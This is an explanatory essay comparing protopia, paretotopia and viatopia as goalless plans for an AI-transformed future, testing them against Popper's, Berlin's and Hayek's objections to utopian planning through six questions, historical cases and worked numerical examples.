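# Protopia, Paretotopia and Viatopia: Planning the AI Future Without a Fixed Destination

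## What protopia, paretotopia and viatopia are

Protopia, paretotopia and viatopia are three proposals for aiming at a good future without first describing a perfect society. Protopia, coined by the American writer Kevin Kelly, is a future that gets slightly better each year but always has problems. Paretotopia, from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, refers to futures within reach that a wide range of people and states today would strongly prefer to the present. Viatopia, from the philosopher William MacAskill, is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, meaning one almost as good as the best feasible future. Drexler and MacAskill devised their proposals with advanced AI in mind, while Kelly was thinking about technology in general and brought AI in later.

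### Why people plan for a world after superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. The transition is the period in which society goes from not having superintelligence to having it.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI is advancing fast enough that it is hard to treat the subject as remote. The evaluation group METR tests public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which is used to build the next models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

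In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without any AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they did not think these would change the conclusion. The case for planning doesn't depend on the 2027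 date, because even if the forecast is ten years too early, that leaves little time for questions that philosophers have argued over since Plato.

The planners worry most about how many decisions might fall due at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss a century of change happening within a decade. The challenges they list range from AI takeover and new weapons to the status of digital minds and the governance of outer space. They devote a section to which challenges can be left for a safe superintelligence to solve, and they point to some that arise early and to windows of opportunity that close early. One reader had suggested waiting for such help in a comment on MacAskill's essay on viatopia. But if a small group has taken control of the most capable systems before any trustworthy adviser exists, good advice will come too late for everyone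 else.

AI companies have begun to publish this kind of thinking too. In September 2026, the DeepMind Institute, part of Google's AI laboratory, published an essay by the Cambridge researcher Stephen Cave. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. Eight months earlier, MacAskill had complained that almost no one was offering a positive vision of life after superintelligence. He acknowledged that the heads of AI companies had named benefits, such as cures for disease and radical abundance. But these describe the present world with more money and better health, and he expects society to change thoroughly.

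### Utopia as a story and utopia as a plan

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 from Greek parts meaning "no place", and most utopias since have been stories. These stories let readers look at their own society from outside, but they needn't explain how to reach the society they describe. Wells (1905) acknowledged this by calling *A Modern Utopia* "a holiday from politics and movements and methods".

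The same description can also be used as a plan. The planner starts with a blueprint, a detailed account of the ideal society, and works backwards, judging each measure by whether it brings the world closer to that ideal. Any mistake in the blueprint therefore carries over into every step taken towards it. Suppose a town council has settled on a future without cars. As a story, that future might make residents see their street differently. A council that treats it as a plan will use it to decide which garages to demolish this year, and will see residents who want to keep their garages as obstacles.

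MacAskill gives a reason to expect mistakes about what an ideal society looks like. Writers since Plato's *Republic* have described supposedly perfect societies that later readers find repellent, and each generation was confident that it was right. Wells, who wrote utopias himself, had earlier doubted that anyone had ever warmed to the idea of being a citizen of Plato's republic, or could stand a month of the public virtue that More had planned. These arguments only concern descriptions of utopia, and someone who dislikes every utopia so far may still think the next one will be better. Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Friedrich Hayek raised weightier objections about what happens when someone with power tries to build one.

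### Wells's moving utopia

The idea of aiming for a better future without specifying its final form is more than a century old. H. G. Wells opened *A Modern Utopia* (1905) by rejecting the utopias planned before Darwin as static, with one healthy and virtuous generation following another exactly like it for ever. He argued that if everything alive keeps changing, no arrangement of human life can be final, so a modern utopia must be "kinetic" and take shape "not as a permanent state but as a hopeful stage", with a long climb of further stages to follow.

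Wells applied this idea to both language and competition. His utopians share one language, but every speaker alters it slightly. He rejected the perfect scientific language that some reformers wanted, because adopting it would mean assuming that human thought had already reached its final form. He also kept the competition between individuals that earlier utopias had left out, promising only to "order and humanise the conflict", in which people would still succeed or fail.

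Kelly's protopia keeps Wells's idea that there will always be new problems, and MacAskill's viatopia keeps his idea of society as a stage. Wells's scheme also warns that giving up a fixed end does not by itself get rid of the planner. His utopia has no final state, but it still needs a whole planet under a single world government, because he reasoned that any state strong enough to shut out the modern world would be strong enough to rule it.

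### What each proposal puts in place of a destination

Kelly, long associated with the magazine *Wired*, introduced protopia in May 2011 in *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering critics who kept calling him a technological utopian, and said he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. He expected a state a little better than yesterday's, with as many new problems as new benefits. The word caught on quickly. By that autumn, a notice from the World Future Society (2011) reported that another futurist, Heather Schlegel, wanted to take the idea further and have "protopians" go after big problems. Kelly did not write out his case in full until July 2026, when he put the improvement at perhaps one or two per cent a year, compounding. He also called protopia "more a direction than a destination", though he had used the word "destination" for it in 2011.

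Drexler presented paretotopia at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) considers what would happen to human conflict if AI multiplied the available resources a thousandfold. He plotted the holdings of two rivals on a graph and called the region where both come out far ahead "Paretotopia". He argued that with so much available, taking nearly everything would bring a rival little more than a reasonable share would, and would risk a fight. In August 2024 he set out the argument again in an essay of the same title for his newsletter, AI Prospects. A future qualifies as paretotopian if a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer it to what they have, so the concept doesn't specify a single destination.

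Paretotopia takes its name from the Pareto improvement, an economic term for a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. If two nurses swap shifts because one wants Friday evening free and the other wants Sunday morning, the swap is a Pareto improvement as long as nobody else on the ward is worse off. If it leaves a third nurse working Sunday with a colleague she dislikes, it no longer qualifies, however much the first two gain. The gains don't have to be shared fairly, so a change that gives one side nearly all of the benefit and the other very little still qualifies. Drexler loosens the definition when he applies it to whole futures. He asks that *almost* everyone be better off and *almost* no one worse off, which prevents a single loser from blocking everything but leaves open how many losers are too many.

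MacAskill named viatopia in August 2025 in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. One paragraph of the series describes it as a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, "whatever they may be" (MacAskill, 2025). Forethought published an essay on the idea, *Viatopia* (2026), on 7 January 2026. The name means "by way of this place", and MacAskill proposes aiming for a waystation instead of a final destination. He draws a comparison with travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they ought to end up but do know that they should get to high ground and look around. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what it values before it commits itself. MacAskill now treats that as one possible viatopia.

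He already knew both earlier proposals. He likes much about protopia but thinks it insufficient for the transition, because a rule of solving the most urgent problem first gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. In a note to the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he says Drexler makes a powerful case that AI-driven abundance gives people reason to work together. Kelly's fuller statement came out half a year after the criticism of protopia and does not respond to it.

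### Lock-in and expected value

Two further notions do much of the work in MacAskill's proposal, and they matter for judging the other two as well.

Lock-in is a situation that later people can't change, or can change only with great difficulty. For example, an old town's lanes were laid out for carts and now cause traffic jams nobody intended, but widening them would mean demolishing much of the town. MacAskill and Moorhouse count value lock-in among the main challenges of the transition, because advanced AI might let whoever holds power at one moment fix their own values in place permanently. If that can happen, a plan that relies on later correction is vulnerable, because people may no longer be able to make the correction. Lock-in isn't always bad, though. MacAskill wants the institutions of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is also a degree of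 lock-in.

Expected value is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. You multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add the products together. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £200 has an expected value of £2, so it is a poor buy at £3, even though someone will win.

MacAskill applies the same calculation to the future of humanity. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future after that would be only a tenth as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is therefore 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of two points. Leaving the chance of survival unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. The numbers are illustrative,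 though he describes them as close to his own views, and they are the reason he thinks preventing disaster is not enough of a plan. He is less sure that anyone knows how to achieve the larger gain, and he calls this doubt the strongest argument against his approach.

Expected value is also harder to work out for the long-run future than for a raffle, where the prize is in pounds and the buyer can count the tickets. There is no agreed unit for valuing futures, and the future happens only once, so both the values and the probabilities are somebody's judgement. MacAskill's precise definition of viatopia depends on expected value, so two people who weigh the future differently can disagree about whether a given society is a viatopia.

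Plans for the transition will rarely carry one of these three labels. A plan might be a bill to slow the training of new models or a treaty to share the proceeds of automation. Anyone who has to vote on it or carry it out needs to be able to tell which of the three ideas it rests on, what would have to be true for it to work, and whether its makers still have a fixed destination in mind that they no longer describe.

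## Turning the objections to utopia into six questions

Karl Popper, Friedrich Hayek and Isaiah Berlin each attacked a different part of utopian planning. Popper, a philosopher of science, objected to choosing an ideal society and then working backwards from it. Hayek, an economist, argued against central planning, and his argument applies equally to planners with no ideal society in mind. Berlin, a historian of ideas, attacked the belief that all good things could exist together. Their arguments yield six questions to ask about a plan, including one whose makers say they have no destination.

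### Disagreement about the ideal

Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in 1947, starts from some reasoning that sounds like common sense. An action is rational only if it serves some end, so a rational politics must first settle what the best society would be and then look for the way there. He called this view "Utopianism" and thought it led to violence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

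1. Science can show people how to reach an end, but it can't choose between ultimate ends. No amount of physics will tell a scientist whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb.
2. Argument therefore won't always settle a disagreement about the ideal society.
3. The utopian method needs a settled end, because the planner judges every measure by it.
4. So the planner must win over or crush people who have a different ideal.
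5. The work takes a long time, and people change their minds as society changes. If the end changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one.
6. So the planner must also stop people from changing their minds, which takes propaganda, the suppression of criticism and the destruction of all opposition.

Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. People who disagree about ultimate ends often vote, compromise or keep out of each other's way. Popper didn't think ends were beyond the reach of reason either, since he was arguing about them himself. Violence becomes likely when a plan requires everyone to share one end and gives dissenters no way out. A monastery has a very definite ideal of life, but it does little harm as long as the monks can leave. So the thing to ask is: *does the plan need an agreed final state?*

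Popper reminded his audience how many religious wars people had fought in the name of love and gentleness. French Catholics and Protestants fought on and off for more than thirty years before Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598. The edict let Protestants worship in certain places and hold public office, and it worked without anyone having to agree about salvation. Louis XIV, who wanted a single faith, revoked it in 1685, and many Protestants fled the country.

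Popper advised fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease, because people agree about these much more easily than about ideals. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, replies that fighting evils is hard to separate from pursuing ideals. Popper's scientific standard of rationality covers the choice of means, but a reformer who decides which evil to fight first is choosing an end. If reason can't guide that choice, the reformer's starting point is as arbitrary as the utopian's. People don't always agree about evils, either; slaveholders did not consider slavery one. Popper could answer that he only claimed agreement was *easier*, and that a quarrel over whether to build hospitals or schools first is unlikely to start a war. That seems right, but it means that fighting evils differs from pursuing ideals only in degree, when Popper seemed to claim a difference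 in kind.

### Mistakes that nobody can trace

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper calls his alternative to utopian planning "piecemeal social engineering". The reformer changes one institution at a time to deal with a particular evil, then adjusts it in light of the results, much as an engineer improves a machine through small changes to an existing design.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the case for working this way is largely about evidence. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform, partly because the people who staff an institution never behave quite as its designers intended. A government that changes one thing at a time has some chance of finding out what each change did. If a town changes its school hours, bus routes and housing rules in the same month and truancy doubles, nobody can tell which change was responsible or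 which one to reverse.

Utopian planners face the same difficulty across a whole society. They end up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning", and when people don't fit the plan, they try to remould the people. That takes enormous power, and a government with that much power tends to silence the critics who could have pointed out its mistakes. Popper thought such plans attracted people partly for aesthetic reasons. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he blamed "dreams of a beautiful world" for persuading people to replace reason with hope for political miracles.

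The test that follows has three parts: *can people see the plan's errors, trace them to a cause, and undo them?* A plan can pass one part and fail another. For example, people know why the dodo died out but cannot bring it back.

Soviet collectivisation failed all three. The government forced peasants onto collective farms, and agricultural production dropped steeply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the deaths at some 10 million, partly from starvation and partly because the leadership murdered peasants who resisted. The government also suppressed criticism of its programmes, so the people who could see the error best were the least able to report it. Yet when Popper was writing his two books against utopian planning, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He still thought of the revolution as progressive, and the outside world didn't know the full extent of the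 harm. Since Popper misapplied his own distinction between piecemeal and utopian planning, planners should be slow to trust their own judgement of which kind they are doing.

The best reply to Popper is that large reforms have sometimes worked. On 5 July 1948 the British government brought almost all the country's hospitals into the National Health Service without a trial run. Some reforms can't be made in small steps. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in September 1967, all vehicles had to switch at the same time.

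Popper had already accepted part of this. He said that people had realised many ideals that others once declared impossible, and he recommended a minimum income for everybody and an international police force, both large reforms. The size of a reform is a poor guide to whether it is safe. The health service was enormous, but it was one service, and patients, doctors and members of parliament could all complain about it. When demand for free spectacles and dentures far exceeded the estimates, the government began to charge for them in 1951.

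### Goods that exclude one another

Berlin came to his objection by reading Machiavelli. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988 as "On the Pursuit of the Ideal", he said he had found that most of the great philosophers believed every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Machiavelli made him doubt the last of these beliefs. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which needed bold rulers and proud, patriotic citizens, and he saw that people who practised Christian humility would never build it. He thought nobody could combine the two moralities, though he didn't call either one false.

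From this, Berlin argued that a society with every good thing in full is incoherent, not merely unattainable. People pursue some things for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy. Some of these conflict by their nature, and more resources would not change that. A judge who always applies the law with full rigour can't also be merciful, and, as Berlin put it, "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Even a perfect society could not remove such conflicts, because a justice that never conflicted with mercy would not be what anyone now means by justice.

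Berlin thought there were many real values, not just matters of taste like preferring coffee to champagne, and that people can understand another culture's values without wanting to live by them. This makes planning harder, because a planner can't dismiss the losing side of a conflict as confused. The planner has to ask, *does the plan leave room for goods that exclude one another?* Berlin mentions a case where revolutionaries left no room. In both the French and the Russian revolutions, they demanded that children denounce their parents, because they valued loyalty to the new society so highly that they treated loyalty to a parent as a crime.

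Berlin's argument rules out a perfect society, but it doesn't show that a very good one is impossible. Total liberty and total equality can't exist together, but a great deal of both might. Berlin accepted this, and warned against dramatising the conflicts, because people in different societies agree about a good deal. He advised preventing extreme suffering first, then striking balances between values such as liberty and equality, without treating any balance as final. Some conflicts do come from scarcity. A hospital that has to choose between a scanner and more nurses could have both if it had more money. Different communities could also live by different mixtures of values, though somebody in each would still have to protect the weak from the strong.

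It also applies to planners who have no final state in mind. Anyone who says society is better this year than last has weighed some goods against others, whether or not they noticed. For example, an education ministry that measures schools only by exam marks has chosen marks over a happy childhood where the two conflict.

### Knowledge that no one person has

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, set out what a planner would have to know to run an economy well. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best arrangement, the rate at which people would trade one good for another has to be the same in every use. Suppose one factory would give up three tonnes of copper for another tonne of tin, and a second factory would give up a tonne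 of tin for only one tonne of copper. Swapping two tonnes of copper for one of tin would leave both better off, so the metal is not yet being put to its best use.

But no mind has all those facts, and Hayek thought none could. Millions of people each hold incomplete and often contradictory pieces of them. Much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half-empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change from day to day. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to decide.

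That person still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argued that the price system provides this information. In his example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and thousands of buyers use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know what happened. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued that planners could do without markets for the means of production, because consumers who value finished goods also value whatever goes into making them. Hayek replied that planners could work out those values only if they already knew all the conditions of supply, which nobody does.

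*Does the plan need knowledge that no planner can have?* In 1947 the British government began clearing bush in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, where it hoped to grow groundnuts on more than three million acres. Local farmers knew that the rains at the main site were unreliable. The soil there also baked so hard in the dry season that machines struggled to lift the nuts. The government gave up in 1951, after losing tens of millions of pounds.

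A defender of planning can cite Hayek, who accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though he added that somebody has to choose them. Central direction can work well when a task depends mainly on such knowledge. The World Health Organization co-ordinated the campaign that ended smallpox, whose last natural case occurred in 1977, but the campaign relied on local workers to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Prices also leave out information. The price of tin doesn't reflect the harm done when a mine poisons a river, unless somebody makes the mine pay for it.

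Advanced AI may weaken Hayek's argument further, because it could collect and use far more local detail than any ministry could in 1945. It would do less to weaken his claim that only individuals know how important their different goals are to them. People often don't know this themselves until they have to choose, and if an AI chooses for them, they may never find out.

### Losses now for gains later

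Both Popper and Berlin feared that planners would treat living people as raw material. Popper insisted that no generation should suffer for the sake of later ones, because the promised happiness may never arrive and every generation has an equal right to consideration. He added that the same reasoning would justify sacrificing the next generation to the one after it, and so on, so nobody would ever enjoy the result. He thought it made no difference how great the promised happiness was or how many generations would share it, so his view rules out using expected value to justify misery now.

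Berlin explained how sincere people come to accept such bargains. If someone truly believes that a final solution is possible, no sacrifice will seem too great, because the gain is mankind's permanent happiness. If they also believe that they alone know the way, they will dismiss other people's objections as ignorance. Berlin attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, who he said sacrificed people for a happiness that never came.

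A planner can reach the same conclusion without believing in a perfect final state. Suppose a measure will certainly ruin 1,000 people but has a one in a million chance of saving ten billion people later. The expected number saved is 10,000, so a planner who simply compares the totals will go ahead.

So one question to ask of any plan is *who bears losses now for gains later?* The answer can be uncomfortable even for a reform that nearly everyone now admires. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners. The people they had enslaved received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

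Popper's rule is too demanding as a strict prohibition, though. When a city builds sewers, its residents put up with years of expense and mess, and much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Refusing such sacrifices also has victims, since a generation that leaves a danger for its grandchildren sacrifices them to its own comfort. Popper himself accepted duties to the next generation, and Berlin thought that sacrifices for short-term goals might be right in desperate circumstances. A planner can respect the objection without banning every sacrifice by considering whether the people who bear it have agreed to it, whether they will see any of the benefit, and how likely the benefit is.

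### Rulers whom nobody can remove

Popper thought Plato had started from the wrong question in wanting the wise to rule. Nobody can guarantee wise rulers, so it is more useful to ask how to stop bad or incompetent ones from doing too much damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was Popper's main reason for defending democracy. Elections let people remove a government regularly and without bloodshed, and the defence holds even if the majority is often wrong. Popper called the basic problem of politics "the control of the controller", as quoted by Cornelissen, and he wanted other institutions to balance the rulers' power as well.

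For a plan, this objection becomes the question *who decides, and can anyone remove them?* The Labour government that created the National Health Service lost the election of October 1951 and left office that month, but its Conservative successors kept the service. Voters were able to remove the government without ending its plan, and they could also have kept the government and ended the plan.

The strongest reply is that rulers who fear the next election may neglect anything whose benefits come after it. For this reason, many democracies shield judges and central bankers from immediate control by voters. Elections also leave gaps in protection, because foreigners, children and people not yet born can't vote, however much a plan affects them, and dismissing a government doesn't reverse what it has already done. Popper wrote comparatively little about how to design institutions that would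 fill these gaps. His question is still useful because good intentions can hide the fact that a kind planner is as hard to remove as a cruel one if nobody has the power to do it.

### What remains when the destination goes

A government might say that it has no picture of the ideal society, but that each year it will hand the public service with the longest waiting times over to an AI system. This modest-sounding plan could easily go as follows.

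| Question | How the plan could turn out |
|---|---|
| **Fixed end:** does the plan need an agreed final state? | No. The government only has to find this year's longest queue. |
| **Correction:** can people see its errors, trace them and undo them? | The old staff have moved on, and nobody remembers how to run the services without the system. |
| **Value conflict:** does it leave room for goods that exclude one another? | Patients who would rather wait and see a doctor they know no longer have the choice. |
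| **Knowledge:** does it need what no planner can know? | One clerk knew which families never open their letters. The system has only the records. |
| **Sacrifice:** who bears losses now for gains later? | Staff lose their jobs this year, and the public gets shorter queues in a few years' time. |
| **Authority:** who decides, and can anyone remove them? | The contract runs for thirty years. Voters can dismiss the minister but not the supplier. |

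The plan passes the first test and fails the other five. Only the question about a fixed end and part of the question about value conflict concern a plan's destination. A planner who promises a society with every good in full is aiming at something incoherent, and can avoid this by dropping the promise. But the patients who liked their old doctor lost out because the government counted only waiting times, and it would have done so with or without a utopia in mind. The questions about correction, knowledge, sacrifice and authority are entirely about method and power. Protopia, paretotopia and viatopia therefore don't escape the objections of Popper, Berlin and Hayek just because they don't describe a perfect society.

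Failing one of these tests isn't always a reason to reject a plan, because every large reform fails some of them to a degree. Failures of correction and authority deserve the most weight where lock-in is possible. If people can still correct a plan and remove its makers, they may be able to repair an unfair sacrifice or a badly chosen measure later, but lock-in could prevent this. Planners who take lock-in seriously may therefore want people to accept real losses now to avoid it, which is the kind of bargain that Popper and Berlin most distrusted.

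## Steering by small improvements

Protopia has no final state to agree on, so it avoids the quarrel over ideals that Popper thought would end in violence. Its supporters still need to know whether each change has made things better, and Kelly relies on a procedure that people can repeat indefinitely to find out.

### Measure, correct and start again

Kelly outlines the procedure in his 2026 essay. People keep watch on the things they have already made and invent remedies for any harm they find. Once a remedy is in daily use, they measure its effects as well. They compare its harms with the old harms, because Kelly thinks every remedy does some damage of its own. The steps are roughly these:

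1. Choose a pressing problem.
2. Make a limited change to deal with it.
3. Measure the benefits and harms once people are living with the change.
4. Compare the new harms with the old ones, then keep, adjust or reverse the change.
5. Start again with the problem that is now most pressing, which may be one the change created.

British shipping safety improved in much this way. In the 1870s many shipowners overloaded their ships, and sailors drowned. Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, campaigned against overloading, and in 1876 Parliament made owners paint a line on the hull to show how low the ship could safely sit in the water. But the law let owners choose where to put the line, so a reckless owner could paint it too high. Parliament corrected the mistake in 1890 by taking that decision away from them.

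Comparing harms is hard because somebody has to decide which ones count. In a Big Think video, Kelly praises the Amish, a North American Christian group that avoids much modern technology, for deciding this deliberately. An Amish community considers whether a device will help keep it together and give its members more time with one another. The Amish were slow to accept mobile phones but are now adopting them because the phones connect their scattered settlements. Kelly thinks other Americans choose their technology less carefully and don't choose it collectively at all.

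Kelly doesn't explain how they could. A few hundred people who share a religion can agree on what a telephone is for, but a whole country will find that much harder. Its people may avoid a dispute about the ideal society but then have the same dispute about how to measure improvement. Kelly also writes that "we" measure the results, which could mean a regulator, the voters or the company that sells the product.

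### What grows by 1 per cent a year

Kelly's 2011 post on The Technium did not quantify progress or explain why anything would improve when there are as many new problems as new benefits. He explained this in *The Technium*, an interview with the website Edge (Kelly 2014). Before anyone made a stone hammer, nobody could choose between building with one and killing with one. The hammer increased people's power to do both good and harm, but it also gave them a new choice, which Kelly counts as good in itself. Each invention therefore tips the balance very slightly towards good, and he called the slow accumulation of choices civilisation.

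To see what his later figure of one or two per cent a year implies, suppose something grows by a fraction *r* each year. After *t* years it is (1 + *r*)^*t* times its original size.

| Yearly improvement | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 per cent | 1.2 times | 7.2 times | 380 times |

Kelly is right that nobody would notice a 1 per cent improvement in a single year, but that the change would be obvious after three centuries of such growth. But he treats 1 and 2 per cent as much the same, although after 300 years a world that improved by 2 per cent a year would be 19 times better than one that improved by 1 per cent.

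Kelly also leaves unclear what is growing. He writes that a society makes progress if it creates 1 per cent more than it destroys, which is a different measure from the yearly improvement. Suppose a society has 10,000 good things and in one year creates 101 and destroys 100. It has created 1 per cent more than it destroyed, but its stock has grown by only a hundredth of 1 per cent. After 300 years at that rate, it would be about 3 per cent better off. Kelly also describes a world that is 51 per cent good and 49 per cent bad, but that is the balance at one moment and doesn't imply any growth.

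He believes the 1 or 2 per cent shows up in every measurement of safety, health, longevity, rights, literacy and opportunity. Some of these can't grow at that rate for long. Literacy stops at 100 per cent, and a life expectancy of 40 that grew by 1 per cent a year would reach about 790 after three centuries. The gains in literacy and longevity have still been enormous. But anyone who combines them into one figure must decide how much literacy is worth a year of life, and Berlin argued that people can reasonably disagree about such things.

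Choice is a more plausible candidate. Kelly writes that three hundred years ago most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith or baker, and that now they can be web designers or mathematicians. A twentyfold increase in the number of occupations is easy to believe. Choice also suits people who distrust utopias, because a wider range of possible lives helps both the would-be monk and the would-be nightclub owner, and nobody has to decide which of them is living well.

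But options aren't all worth the same. If an AI system offers a translator a thousand new kinds of entertainment but she can no longer earn a living by translating, she has more options than before and may reasonably feel worse off. A new choice for one person can also endanger another. The man with the hammer can choose whether to build or to kill, but his neighbour has no say in it. Kelly accepts that technology sometimes destroys older choices and relies on the net gain. Kelly (2007), in *That We Will Embrace the Reality of Progress*, had already described progress as being for everyone "in aggregate and on average". An average can rise while a large minority loses, so a protopian who measures progress by choice has to look at whose choices are growing.

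### Bernstein, Luxemburg and the goal of socialism

In the 1890s, German socialists argued about whether a movement needs a destination. Many of them expected capitalism to collapse and socialism to replace it. Eduard Bernstein, a leading member of the Social Democratic Party, thought they were wrong. The number of property owners was rising, the middle classes were changing but not disappearing, and factory laws and trade unions were improving workers' lives. He concluded that the party should keep fighting for reforms and stop waiting for a collapse. He wrote that the movement was everything to him and that what people usually called the final aim of socialism was nothing.

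Bernstein meant something milder than protopia, although this sounds like it. In *Evolutionary Socialism*, finished in January 1899, he explained that he still cared about socialist principles and was unconcerned only about the form of the final arrangement. At the end of the book, he withdrew the famous sentence to the extent that it implied that every general aim was worthless. He objected to using theory to fix the path in advance without watching the facts.

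Rosa Luxemburg, a younger Marxist in the same party, objected that Bernstein had turned reform from a means into an end. In *Reform or Revolution*, she called the daily struggle for reforms the only means of working towards socialism. But she argued that people who choose reform *instead of* revolution have chosen "a different goal", a capitalism with fewer abuses, rather than a slower and calmer road to socialism.

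Luxemburg thought reform and revolution would lead to different places. Under feudalism, the law set out who owed labour and dues to whom, so reformers could repeal those privileges one by one. But no law obliges workers to work for a factory owner. They do so because they have no factory of their own. Luxemburg compared Bernstein to a policeman in a Russian story who seizes a rascal by the collar and finds that he isn't wearing one, because a reforming parliament would have no law to repeal.

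She underestimated what a parliament can do. In 1947 the British government took over the coal mines by an ordinary act of parliament. Yet the miners went on working for wages, roughly as she would have expected. Her own party eventually ended up where she had said Bernstein's approach would lead. At Bad Godesberg in 1959 it dropped its commitment to Marxism and accepted private ownership of most industry. By then West German workers could see the alternative in East Germany and few of them wanted it, so the party's change doesn't prove that Bernstein's approach was wrong.

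Luxemburg's point still matters to a protopian, because small steps lead to some destination even if nobody chose it. Suppose a government deals each year with the worst complaint about AI taking people's jobs. It pays for retraining, then insures wages, then raises unemployment benefit. After twenty years, a few companies might own nearly all the productive machines while everyone else lives on a well-run allowance. Each step was an improvement, and the result may be tolerable, but voters never got to compare it with a society in which they owned a share of the machines.

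### Stuck on a low peak

A planner who accepts only improvements can also stop too early. Suppose a city has a list of five ways to run its transport and can move only to a neighbouring option.

| Arrangement | Value |
|---|---|
| Crowded roads | 50 |
| Crowded roads with better traffic lights | 55 |
| Main streets dug up for trams | 40 |
| One short tram line and fewer buses | 30 |
| A full tram network | 90 |

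The city starts with a value of 50. A protopian installs the traffic lights, which raises the value to 55, and stops there because the next change would lower it to 40. Mathematicians call this a local peak. Every neighbouring arrangement is worse, although a much better one lies further off.

Whether the city should build the trams still depends on how likely people are to use them. Suppose the finished network will be worth 90 if people use it and 20 if they don't. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected value is 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 70*p*. This equals 55 when *p* is one half, so the cautious planner is right not to build if the odds are less than even.

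Even that overstates the case for the trams, because it leaves out the years of building. If the two bad stages last five years each, the city loses 15 points a year and then 25, or 200 points in all. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected value of the network is 62, only 7 points better than the traffic lights. At that rate, the city would need about 29 years of trams to make up its losses, and many of the people who lived through the construction would die before then.

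The philosopher Gerald Gaus built a general argument on this problem in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. In a reply to his critics, Gaus (2018) imagined a society that has to settle four matters: the supply of public goods, the supply of private goods, incomes and employment. It can leave each to the market, to officials or to a vote, which gives 81 possible arrangements. Ten such matters would give 59,049. In his example, some democratic socialists rate the justice of four of the 81 arrangements as follows.

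| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Employment | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| **A step towards the ideal** | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| **A step away from it** | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| **The ideal** | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote brings society closer to the ideal. But incomes are still very unequal, so the rich may sway the vote, and the justice score falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes makes them fairer and raises the score to 60. The socialists still see this as a step away from the ideal, because it puts experts in charge where they wanted citizens to decide. They must choose between the improvement and the ideal, and Gaus calls this "The Choice".

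The Choice arises because institutions affect one another. Gaus borrowed the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of genes, in which an organism has *N* genes and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on *K* others. If *K* is zero, the genes contribute independently, and improving them one by one leads to the best possible organism. As *K* rises, local peaks multiply. When every gene depends on all the others, changing a single one can sharply raise or lower the organism's total fitness. Gaus argues that the more institutions an ideal includes and the more they affect each other's justice, the closer The Choice is to certain.

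Gaus's main target is the idealist. People can judge arrangements close to their own fairly well, but they know little about distant ones, including the ideal. Gaus thinks a society that got nearer to its ideal would almost certainly revise it. The idealist therefore gives up a fairly sure gain for an ideal that may turn out to be worth much less. An essay by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, applies this to revolutionaries who opposed the reforms that led to European social democracy. They did so because they knew the reforms made life better and feared that workers would settle for them.

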